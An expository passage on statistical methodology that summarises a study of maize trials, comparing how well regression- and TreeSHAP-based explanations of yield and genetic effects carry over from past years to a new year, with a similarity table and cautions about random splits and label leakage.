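Data collected later can reveal that a pattern held in only one period, which rerunning a model with more seeds cannot do. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, analyzed maize trials from about 270 environments, each one location in one year. They used 16 measures of heat, water and other growing conditions in each environment to explain both the average yield and how strongly yield depended on the plants' genes, measured along the main axis of genetic variation.

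Each explanation is a list of 16 numbers. Regression determines their signs, and an XGBoost model explained with TreeSHAP helps determine their sizes, so the numbers are not ordinary SHAP values. The researchers built one explanation from five years of trials and another from the following year, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. For average yield, the median over five comparisons was 0.83. Before analysing the 2024 data, they predicted the same figure for that year, with a range of 0.76 to 0.94. The result was 0.81.

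The explanations of the genetic effect fared much worse, with a median of 0.30. This was not because they were unstable within a period, as resampling the data showed:

| New year | Similarity between resamples from the same period | Similarity between past years and the new year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

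The cosine similarity of two unrelated lists of 16 numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so most of the figures in the last column are hard to distinguish from chance. Changing the seed would not have revealed this. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi changed the XGBoost seed five times, the 2024 similarity for the genetic effect was 0.265 with a standard deviation of 0.008. That check left the regression unchanged, so it covers only part of the procedure.

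Randomly dividing the environments into two groups, regardless of year, raised the median similarity for the genetic effect from 0.30 to 0.51. Both groups then contained locations that shared the same year's weather. An analyst who used only random splits would have overestimated how well the explanation would hold up the next season.

The low similarities don't prove that the biology changed from year to year. The 2024 data covered only 22 environments, which is few for estimating the effects of 16 correlated measures, and resampling one year's trials can't show what different weather would have done. Some genetic effects did carry over. For grain moisture, the median similarity was 0.86 for the genetic effect and 0.91 for the average.

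Testing on data from new years is a stronger check only for errors that change over time. If next year's labels in a water-quality dataset are computed from the same columns with the same rule, the leaked columns will rank first again. Finding that error requires checking how the labels were made.
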